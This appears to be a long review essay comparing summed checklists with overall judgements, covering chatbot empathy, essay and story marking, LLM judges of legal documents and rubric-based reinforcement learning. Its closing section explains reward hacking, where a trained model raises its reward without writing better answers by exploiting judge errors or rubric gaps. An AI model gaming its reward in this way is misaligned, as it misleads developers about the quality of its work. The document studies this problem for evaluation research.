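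Advice is the clearest candidate for a missing component. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had felt empathy from a chatbot (*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, 2026). The interviewees described five parts of empathy: understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Helping included practical advice and even challenging the user's opinions, neither of which raises a reply's EPITOME score. Memory is another candidate. One user in the study by Suh and colleagues felt heard when the chatbot remembered that they had been cutting their dog's walks short, but a rater who saw only the latest exchange might not realize that the chatbot was recalling an earlier one.

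Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed thought that resonating (sharing another person's emotions) and caring were essential to human empathy but absent from AI. For them, the same sentence could mean less from a chatbot than from a friend, and component scores based only on the words would not reflect that difference.

Adding checklist items for missing components is fairly easy, but it can't settle disagreements between users. Between them, the interviewees described empathy as including both giving actionable advice and avoiding direct solutions. One wanted a chatbot just to listen, while another valued clear directions for dealing with anxiety. A checklist could include both items, but no single set of weights would suit both people.

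Users can differ widely in how much empathy they feel from a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a situation that had upset them. The same prompt generated the advice for everyone. Before the advice appeared, some participants saw a short "thinking" statement about being supportive, some saw one about relying on expertise, and the rest saw none. Felt empathy on a 100-point scale averaged 55.6 with the supportive statement and 45.8 with none, but the standard deviation within each group was around 25 points. Some users felt that the chatbot cared about them, while others found the statement patronizing or fake.

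A component can look useless on average when its effect depends on context. Suppose asking someone about their feelings raises felt empathy by one point when they want to talk and lowers it by one when they feel overwhelmed. If the two situations are equally common and chatbots ask as often in both, the average effect is zero, even though the question changes felt empathy each time. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues generally liked the empathetic version, but said its reflective questions could be too much when she was very stressed.

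A user in the study by Suh and colleagues wrote about the guilt of suing their own sister. The chatbot said that it was really sorry but couldn't help, and that the user should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. An EPITOME rater would probably credit the apology as an expression of concern, but the user felt that the chatbot had refused a cry for help.

Cox and colleagues provide some evidence against a large effect of context. The supportive statement raised average felt empathy by 9.8 points both in conversations about habits and in conversations about feelings, although a few participants said that emotional support was unnecessary when they were only talking about a habit. Both tasks involved a personal problem, though, and the result might be different if one user was suing a sister and another only wanted a shorter email.

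## Essays and short stories marked by trait, by test and as a whole

Nobody can judge an essay's quality with the authority a chatbot user has when reporting how much empathy they felt. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, notes that teachers have no independent way to check a judgement of quality, and argues that marking by criteria often distorts that judgement. He discusses university work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and client interviews. He excludes tasks where the criteria fully define quality. If students have to devise a method for solving a class of problems, for example, a teacher can test how well it works, how long it takes and whether it handles difficult cases.

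### When markers disagree with their own rubric

The university teachers Sadler talked to often did analytic marking in reverse, forming an overall view of a work as they read it and filling in the criterion scores afterwards. Sometimes a work that seemed brilliant was not outstanding on every criterion, or one that did well on every criterion seemed mediocre as a whole. Teachers generally trusted their overall view more, so they commonly adjusted the criterion scores to produce the grade they thought was right. Few told their students or colleagues about this, because it looks like fudging.

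Unlike a halo effect, these adjustments are deliberate. When markers make them, a close match between criterion totals and overall grades is poor evidence that the criteria capture quality.

A teacher can sometimes name what the criteria missed, but has usually told students in advance which criteria will count, and using a new one would break that promise. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists, and could have found more, so any rubric of a practical length leaves most of them out. Criteria also overlap, so after scoring the first few, a marker may find that those scores already cover the next one.

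Sadler calls the underlying problem indeterminacy, meaning that a fixed list of criteria, with a rule for combining the scores, cannot produce the right grade for every work. More precise wording would not solve this, though it might if the criteria were only vague.

He proposes a two-part test. A list of criteria covers quality only if nobody can find or write (1) an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion or (2) a work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality. The second part tests whether the list is sufficient, and reply A to Biscuit's owner shows how a list can fail it.

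The first part is stricter than it needs to be for an additive rubric. If five criteria are worth 20 points each and the top grade starts at 80, an essay that scores 20 on four criteria and 5 on the fifth gets 85. A brilliant essay can therefore have a serious weakness and still get the top grade.

Sadler gives no figures for how often overall views and criterion scores disagree, and says that only the existence of such cases matters for his argument. Their existence is enough to show that a rubric isn't sufficient, but not that it predicts grades badly. He also assumes that each work has a true grade, and that a properly managed overall judgement captures what criteria miss. He admits that this leaves open what a true grade would be. When a teacher's overall view conflicts with the criterion scores, the overall view could be wrong.

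### Experience and rubric type

Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, compared holistic and analytic marking of undergraduate essays over four years. Two assessors independently marked each essay, using a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic guide for 62, but gave every essay both kinds of score. The two scores did not differ significantly, whichever guide the assessors used and however experienced they were. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones did.

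This doesn't refute Sadler, because the same person gave both scores and may have adjusted one to match the other. The finding about experience is more useful, since it suggests that a new rubric is a poor substitute for an experienced marker. But if the experienced assessors also had more influence on the final grade, some of their agreement with it was due to that influence.

Ellison (2026) examined 63 studies from universities in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* and could not establish whether any rubric design works best everywhere, largely because the studies described their rubrics so inconsistently.

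### Comparing overall scores with trait scores

Huynh and colleagues avoided having one marker give both scores by using American school essays that trained raters had scored as a whole and other people had scored on four or five traits, such as organization and word choice. But the two groups had judged slightly different things. For one of the three writing tasks, the raters giving overall scores were told to consider awareness of the audience, which was not one of the traits, and to ignore errors in spelling and grammar, which were covered by a trait score for conventions.

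Any formula for adding up the traits would therefore have been arbitrary, so Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it matched or beat the other on every trait (Pareto dominance). This rule leaves many pairs undecided. If one essay scores 5, 5, 5 and 3 and another scores 3, 3, 3 and 4, the first has the higher total, 18 to 13, but neither ranks above the other because the second scores higher on the last trait.

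Even with this strict rule, Kendall's correlation between the overall and trait scores was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68 for the three tasks. If there were no ties, those figures would mean the two methods agreed on 80% to 84% of pairs. The official guide for one task had allowed for some disagreement, warning raters that its list of features "cannot perfectly describe every response" at a given score.

Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, then gave the essays both overall and trait scores. With the original rubrics, each model's overall scores agreed with its trait scores at 0.67 to 0.82, more closely than the human scores did. One reason is that the same model gave both scores, whereas the human scores came from different people. The models may also have a halo effect of their own.

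### What changed agreement between people and models

Huynh and colleagues also used a set of 250 chatbot responses to written instructions. Three experts had rated each response from 1 to 5 and separately answered a yes-or-no question about each part of the instruction. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was 0.54 on the overall ratings. On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation was only 0.17 when GPT-4o answered them all at once, because it answered yes too readily, but 0.46 when it answered each one in a separate request. Asking the questions separately therefore closed most of the gap, but did not make the checklist better than an overall rating.

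Sample essays and background information about the task also helped GPT-4o. Its correlation with people's scores for word choice on one task rose from 0.44 to 0.55 when it had both and scored each trait separately. Llama benefited less consistently. Agreement was also higher when the experts agreed among themselves. GPT-4o's correlation with the average overall rating of the chatbot responses was 0.79 when all three experts gave the same rating, 0.56 when two did, and 0.22 when all three differed.

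Splitting an essay's quality into traits helped mainly on the task with the most complicated overall scoring guide. There, GPT-4o matched people better on four of the five traits than on the overall score. On the other two tasks, when it scored all the traits at once, it matched them better on the overall score than on any trait except content. Huynh and colleagues suspect that their ways of combining scores lowered agreement. Pareto dominance is sensitive to disagreement on a single trait, and a plain share of yes answers weights every part of an instruction equally, though some parts matter more than others.

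*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compared five openly available models with human raters on much larger collections of essays, measuring agreement by weighted kappa. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on overall scores, and its marks were only 0.05 points too low on average. On essays by English learners, it reached 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar and 0.22 for conventions. It marked grammar and conventions about a point too harshly on a five-point scale.

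Most of that low agreement comes from the harshness. For this kind of kappa,

kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of model's scores + variance of human scores + bias²)

For grammar, the standard deviations were 0.54 and 0.69 and the bias was −1.04. Setting the bias alone to zero raises kappa from 0.20 to about 0.49. The model therefore ranked essays on grammar much better than its raw scores suggest, and adding a point to every mark would correct most of the error. An additive rubric that used the raw scores would penalize every essay and be unfair to an English learner whose total was compared with a human-marked one.

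Detailed descriptions of each score level helped this model with overall scores but made it worse at scoring traits, where a bare list of trait names worked better. The tests did not include the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

### Where the points came from in a Korean study

A checklist total can hide which items produced it. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria item by item. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature had used it to score 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays. Four language models, including GPT-4o, wrote six each and were told to write at elementary-, middle- or high-school level.

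The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' essays 53.4, a lead of 18.35. The table shows the five criteria that added most to this lead and the three on which the students were clearly ahead.

| Criterion (maximum points) | Students | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
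| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative wording (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for nearly 45% of the AI essays' lead. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 AI ratings for register were also full marks. The rubric gave half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework the readers had based it on gave expression 10 points out of 45.

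But the AI essays would still be about 10 points ahead without the spelling and register criteria. The students did better on four criteria, so unlike reply B to Biscuit's owner, they could win under different weights. Those four criteria took 5.04 points off the AI essays' lead and the other twelve added 23.39, so the four would need about 4.6 times their present weight to produce a tie.

Readers disagreed most about the qualities on which the students did best. The intraclass correlation for the three readers' averaged scores was 0.82 for the total, but 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing. On phrasing, one reader rated all four models above the students, and another rated the students above all four. The rubric is therefore weak evidence that the students were more creative.

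The coarse scales may explain some of the disagreement. Creative content was a yes-or-no item worth 10 points, so a small difference of opinion could change an essay's total by 10. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI. While scoring each new essay, they guessed whether AI had written it, and a reader who suspected AI might have been less willing to call the essay creative.

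The students' average score rose from 42.5 in elementary school to 64.0 in high school, and the AI lead shrank from about 25 points to 9. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two student essays from each level. The rubric was the same at every level. It gave full marks for perfect spelling, which may have been a fault if the aim was to write like an elementary-school pupil.

### Fourteen tests of a short story

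In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) built a checklist for creativity in writing, which seems especially hard to itemize. Their Torrance Test of Creative Writing uses four dimensions from an older psychological test of creative thinking: the number, variety, originality and detail of a person's ideas. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 ways to assess these in fiction, and the researchers grouped the proposals into 14 yes-or-no tests.

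The tests cover matters such as pacing, character development and whether the ending feels earned, and nearly all require literary judgement. One test is whether the parts of a story form "a unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", which a reader could hardly answer without an overall opinion of the story. So the checklist still depends on people with what Sibley calls taste, and only adds up their judgements.

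The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and summarized each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from every summary, making 48 stories including the originals. Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, marked the stories without knowing who wrote them. Three experts judged each story, then ranked the four stories with the same plot.

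| Source of stories | Tests passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 11.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2 |

The *New Yorker* stories failed about two tests each on average, and only 61% of the verdicts on their characters were passes. The list therefore fails the first part of Sadler's test, because a story can be very good without passing everything. The researchers had expected this and treated no single test as essential. Experts preferred the *New Yorker* story to the three AI stories 89% of the time, which fits the checklist totals. But they ranked the stories after completing the checklist, and any sensible method would probably detect such large differences in quality.

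### Why experts agreed more on the total

The experts agreed moderately on single tests, with an average kappa of 0.41 and a range from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for originality of theme. Their totals correlated at 0.69. Sadler had noticed that university teachers also often agreed on a grade but not on the criterion scores behind it.

Two experts can give a story the same total while disagreeing about individual tests. Suppose one passes it on tests 1 to 9 and the other on tests 4 to 12. Both give it 9 out of 14, though they disagree about six tests. This can happen when one expert is more generous about the ending and the other about the characters, because these differences cancel out in the total.

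The usual formula for averaging shows how much agreement this could produce. If all 14 tests measured the same quality, and each expert's errors on different tests were independent, an agreement of 0.41 on single tests would give a correlation between totals of

14 × 0.41 / (1 + 13 × 0.41) = 0.91

The actual figure of 0.69 is well below that. The tests probably measure somewhat different things, and an expert's errors are probably correlated across tests. An expert who dislikes a story may fail it on many tests at once, and adding up the results doesn't remove that kind of error.

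The stronger agreement on totals does not confirm that the tests are additive, although Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that it does. Averaging nearly always makes scores more reliable, whether or not creativity is a sum. The wide gap between the *New Yorker* and AI stories also makes it easier for experts' totals to correlate. The result supports using the total to compare stories, but it gives less reason to trust the individual verdicts, which a writer would need to improve a story.

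The low scores for AI stories are for models from 2023. In the next study, trained annotators considered some fiction and other creative pieces by later models fit to publish, but the study did not compare these with stories by professional authors. The 2023 models were also poor judges, since their verdicts on the 14 tests had almost no correlation with the experts'.

### Pairs matched for grammar, facts and length

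Good spelling and sound structure helped the Korean AI essays earn high totals, and a judge may rely on such features and notice little else. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and roughly equal in length, so that the remaining differences would be in qualities like originality, style and emotional effect.

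Twenty language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, wrote the texts, which ranged from poems and fantasy stories to eulogies and product manuals. Trained annotators gave each text an overall score from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and suitable for publication, and a 2 meant well structured and complete but predictable, like the work that Sadler's teachers found mediocre even though it met every criterion. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least a point. The median score of the preferred texts was 3 in both languages.

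The study then checked how often automated judges chose the text that people preferred. Some of these judges were reward models, which developers use to score responses when training a language model.

| Type of judge | Models | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that give only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason before judging | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
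| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

The common type of reward model, which gives only a score, was barely better than guessing, although such models can reach 95% on a standard test of safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that these models have mainly learned to detect errors. That is plausible, but the sample was small, and one of the four models was designed for mathematics. Two of the models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out would raise the average to only 53.5%.

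Some of the English pairs must also not have been perfectly matched in length, because the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Only two of the three annotators had to agree, so even a careful human reader would sometimes choose the other text.

Reasoning before judging helped less than the best result suggests. The reward model behind that result scored 81.8% in English but 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reward models that reasoned first scored between 50% and 63%. Among the general language models, reasoning made no clear difference. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was right on only 48.1% of the English pairs, while the best general model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7% without a special reasoning mode. The most successful reward model had been trained specifically for judging as well as reasoning, and the study did not separate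 the effects of the two.

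## AI answers judged by summed checklist and by overall preference

A fair comparison of checklists and overall preferences needs a standard of quality that comes from neither. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues tried to create one by having Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. They took 30 tasks from the legal-AI company Harvey, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour or explaining the possible objections to a subpoena. The instructions for each document set a single level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

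Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years in practice, judged the results. On each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or chose the better document in each of the three pairs. Legal experts had written a different rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 items. Some items deducted points, for example for invented material. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

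The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on each task to rank the three levels, the ranking from choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores. Choosing was also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, compared with 4.7 for scoring.

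### Why pooling makes the gap so much larger

The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the gap between 66.9% and 54.2%, although both describe the same judgements. The difference in scale explains a small part of this, because the two win rates correspond to correlations of only about 0.34 and 0.08.

The rest comes from pooling. With 1,530 choices spread over 30 tasks and three pairs of levels, each pair of levels has about 17 choices. If each choice is right with probability 0.669, independently of the others, the chance that most of the 17 are right is

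Σ C(17, k) × 0.669ᵏ × 0.331¹⁷⁻ᵏ = 0.93, summing over k from 9 to 17

The same calculation with 0.542 gives only 0.64. Yang and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model for the choices and averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a majority vote, but their results are similar. The pooled choices put two levels in the right order 91% of the time, and the pooled rubric scores did so 57% of the time.

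So the 0.908 applies to a panel of about 17 lawyers. A single lawyer asked which of two drafts is better will give the intended answer about two times in three.

Pooling helped the rubrics even less than the calculation predicts, probably because their errors were not all random. If a rubric tends to give "good" documents more points than "excellent" ones, having more lawyers apply it only makes the wrong order more certain. A panel's choices can also share an error, and the panelists in this study may have shared a preference for long documents.

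### Ties and penalties

The lawyers' rubric totals varied widely, so the rubrics didn't fail because nearly every document got full marks. Yang and colleagues also checked each item except the penalties, comparing the points for every document at one level with the points for every document at another. Single items rarely distinguished the levels.

| Levels compared | Higher level got more points | Same points | Higher level got fewer points |
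|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

The median rubric had 12 items. At these rates, only about three would separate an excellent document from an intermediate one, and each of those would favour the excellent document 57% of the time. On an item such as "the memo mentions a deadline", a passing mention earns the same credit as a careful discussion.

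Penalties made little difference when lawyers applied the rubrics but changed the results substantially when GPT-5.4 did. Before penalties, GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which matched their intended order. It then deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent documents scored lowest. Removing the penalties raised the share of tasks on which excellent documents had a higher average score than intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. Much of the problem for this judge was therefore how the rubric combined its items. Longer documents contain more statements that a judge can fault, and the penalties for those faults can cancel the credit for saying more.

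### Length

The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons the document from the higher level was also longer. Someone who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To estimate how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return to 300 pairs that each included an excellent document and a weaker, shorter one. Claude had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers now preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

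The researchers assume that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Under these assumptions, about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance (0.133 out of 0.203) was associated with length. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%, so the estimate is rough. The model also implies that lawyers comparing documents of equal length would choose the excellent one 57% of the time.

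That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the comparison isn't fair because nobody scored the new documents with rubrics. A preference for length also isn't always a bias, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and Claude may have improved the weaker documents by expanding them. In the original pairs, lawyers were not significantly more likely to choose the longer document when the difference in length was greater.

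All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges also did better when choosing between documents than when scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the document from the higher level 89.0% of the time, but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. Length alone would have identified the higher-level document 99.3% of the time, so the 89.0% is weak evidence of legal judgement.

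### What the legal study cannot show

The rubrics may have measured something other than the qualities the instructions varied. Yang and colleagues examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and matched 80% of them to the six qualities, but most of those items concerned completeness. Such a rubric would barely detect differences in nuance or judgement. Harvey's experts wrote the items to score any answer to the task, and a rubric written for these six qualities might have measured them better.

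Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may recognize persuasive force or strategic judgement without being able to list what produces it. If that explained the advantage of choosing between documents, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from it. But lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the document from the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance. They may also have valued something the instructions didn't vary, such as brevity.

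The design also changes two things at once. Lawyers with a rubric scored one document at a time, item by item, while the others compared two documents as wholes. People often find comparing two things easier than scoring one, whatever they are judging. Having some lawyers give each document a single overall mark, and others compare two documents item by item, would have separated the effects.

The standard may slightly favour comparison, because the researchers checked it partly by having GPT-5.4 choose between documents. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent documents to good ones 69% of the time, and good to intermediate 67% of the time. An attorney with over 30 years of experience also reviewed the method for producing the three levels.

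The study is good evidence that these rubrics were poor at detecting this particular difference between AI documents, but it can't show that the lawyers perceived a holistic quality that no checklist could measure.

### When a checklist helps an LLM judge

In the legal study, the rubric score was a total that the judge could not override. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, instead had an LLM judge answer each item with yes, no or not applicable and then give its own verdict, which is closer to whole-list scoring.

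GPT-4o wrote the checklists under six different sets of instructions, and eight models served as judges. Each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist. The researchers then tried using a checklist only where those verdicts were inconsistent, on the theory that judges need more help with those cases. This selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose between two responses, but in none when they scored single responses from 1 to 5. No type of checklist was best for every judge.

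The researchers then removed items one at a time to see which removals brought the smallest judge's scores closer to human ratings. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the items improved agreement when removed. The researchers read 102 of these items and still considered more than 85% usable. Of the usable items, 77% overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

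Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that the human ratings may be inconsistent. The judge may also have applied a sensible item badly or given it too much weight. Removing an item usually had a small effect, and random changes in the judge's scores could make many harmless items look harmful.

### One rubric or many separate questions

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared ways of giving the same criteria to an LLM judge. In the single-rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. In the list-of-items method, it marked each item in a separate request, and a program added the results. In full decomposition, a language model broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chose their weights using artificial examples.

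Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. The table shows how far their scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a share of the scale. The researchers tested the list of items and full decomposition on different material, so the results don't show which is better.

| Material | Alternative to the single rubric | Error with single rubric | Error with alternative | Judges more accurate with single rubric |
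|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Full decomposition | 0.129 | 0.156 | 5 of 5 |
| AI replies to harmful requests | Full decomposition | 0.119 | 0.257 | 5 of 5 |
| Answers about biology techniques | List of items | 0.168 | 0.146 | 2 of 5 |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | List of items | 0.058 | 0.092 | 5 of 5 |

None of this material tests warmth or grace, and only the essays come close to testing writing quality. Experts had marked the essays on a holistic six-point scale, so the single-rubric judges were following the method that produced the reference scores. Even so, GPT-4.1's error on the essays was almost the same with either method (0.134 and 0.136).

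Full decomposition did worst on the replies to harmful requests. The human raters had judged only whether each reply complied with the request, and splitting that judgment into nine subcriteria may have given partial credit where none was due. Decomposition did best on the biology answers, where the experts' rubrics were lists of up to 22 things the answer should contain. But there were only 48 of these answers, and much of the average gain came from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

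Dev and colleagues' main finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But this figure compares the five judges with weaker models, which also used the single rubric, so it measures the benefit of a better judge rather than of a simpler method. The relevant comparison, shown in the table, favours the single rubric in most cases. A judge using a single rubric is still given all the criteria, so the results are evidence against scoring each part separately, not against writing criteria down.

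### Good and bad rubrics

An LLM judge can agree with human annotators much more often when it has a rubric. *RAVEL* (2026) tested a judge on four kinds of writing task, including editing a text and writing one from start to finish. With its full instructions, the judge agreed with trained annotators with writing backgrounds on 88–92% of pairs. Without the rubric, agreement fell to 72–78%.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found with two small judge models that a bad rubric can be worse than none. They used 300 pairs of answers from a test in which the rejected answer is more polished, so a judge has to look past style. For each pair, the judge's base model wrote several rubrics, each with a short explanation and a list of yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality. The judge then read one rubric, or none, before choosing an answer.

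| Rubric | Accuracy of Tulu3-8B | Accuracy of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The other results show that the judges did not ignore the random rubrics, even though the rubrics made hardly any difference on average. A study that reports only the average effect of adding a checklist could therefore miss large effects in both directions.

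The size of these effects partly reflects how the rubrics were rated. GPT-5 rated a rubric higher if it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, and such a rubric will lead a judge towards the preferred answer. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answer is better, so good rubrics are harder to identify than they were here.

Kawabata and Sugawara responded by training judges to decide whether a rubric was misleading and, if so, to judge without it. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell from 76% to 70%. The smaller loss suggests that some of the harm from a bad checklist comes from being required to follow it, as the lawyers in the legal study were.

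### Which score is the standard

Most of these studies treat human preferences or ratings as correct and count any disagreement against the checklist, but in some cases the overall judgement would clearly be wrong. For example, one checklist item in Furuhashi and colleagues' data is whether a letter has about 250 words. A rater who gives full marks to a 400-word letter probably hasn't counted the words.

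Overall ratings also contain a lot of random error. In that data, three experts rated one of the two sets of responses, and their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.353. The average of three ratings therefore has a reliability of about 0.62, so even a perfect measure would correlate with it at no more than about 0.79.

LLM judges have the same problem when they rate single answers without a checklist. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same answers ten times. Even the steadiest models gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. One judge, Llama 70B, rated the better of two answers strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave a tie in more than 40% of them. (GPT-4's preferences determined which answer counted as better.)

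Averaging more raters reduces random error but does not remove differences in what raters value. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank AI-written research reports by overall preference. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, or 82.9% with half credit for pairs where only one of them declared a tie. An automatic score that averaged four measures, two for content and two for citations, agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with each other. No single measure agreed with them on more than 47.3%.

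Some of the experts also scored individual aspects of the answers. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. An overall preference may therefore be a weighted sum whose weights differ from person to person, as they do in chatbot users' ideas of empathy.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking AI systems but not for checking a single measure. Their automatic measure of how well a report covered the question had 58% to 60% agreement with experts who judged coverage directly, but about 25% agreement with overall preferences. A low correlation between a checklist item and overall preference therefore doesn't show that the item fails to measure what it is meant to.

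Changing the standard can reverse which method performs better. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had LLM judges decide whether an answer was fully supported by a reference text, partly supported or unsupported. An answer that left out half of the reference counted as only partly supported. On one set of questions, judges using a holistic rubric were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than judges that broke the answer into claims and checked each one, probably because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and checking them doesn't show what the answer left out.

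Zhang then relabelled 60 cases by hand, using a looser standard for completeness. This time, the judges that checked each claim did better for every model tested. Under the strict standard, breaking up the reference instead of the answer gave the best results, because it gave the judge a list of what a complete answer should contain. These cases tested factual support rather than taste, but a checklist for warmth could fail in the same way if it checked only what a reply contained and not what the person needed to hear.

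Agreement between judges doesn't show whether a summed checklist or overall preference is the right standard. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI answers to unsolved biomedical questions, a fixed checklist raised the correlation between LLM judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82, but the researchers had not yet compared those scores with experts' judgements.

Researchers can learn more by looking at where checklist scores and overall preferences disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts responses by how far human raters agree before comparing the raters with an LLM judge. If a checklist gives low scores to replies that nearly all readers find warm, it is probably wrong about warmth, because "warm" describes how readers react. If the disagreements are mainly over replies that divide readers, the checklist may just reflect the preferences of some of them. A bias that most readers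 share, such as a preference for longer replies, would still look like consensus. Detecting it takes an experiment like the one with the rewritten legal documents.

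## Training language models on summed criteria

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers use an LLM judge's scores to change the model that writes the answers, so a scoring error can teach the model a bad writing habit. The same error in an evaluation of finished answers would leave those answers unchanged. Editors who rewrote texts to suit readability formulas were in a similar position, but training makes hundreds of small adjustments to a model to raise its score.

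### How the training works

Each training step starts with a prompt, such as a patient's question. The model writes several responses to it, often 8 or 16. An LLM judge then decides which of the prompt's criteria each response meets, and a program combines the verdicts into a reward, usually with a weighted sum. The program compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

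Suppose four responses earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.14, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the fourth and less likely to produce responses like the first.

If all the responses in a group meet a criterion, or none do, that criterion has no effect on the update. A model that never makes the right diagnosis therefore learns nothing from the criterion for diagnosis, but it can quickly learn to meet a criterion for a reminder to drink water if half its responses already include one.

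### When the judge is wrong

A model can raise its reward without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen because the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

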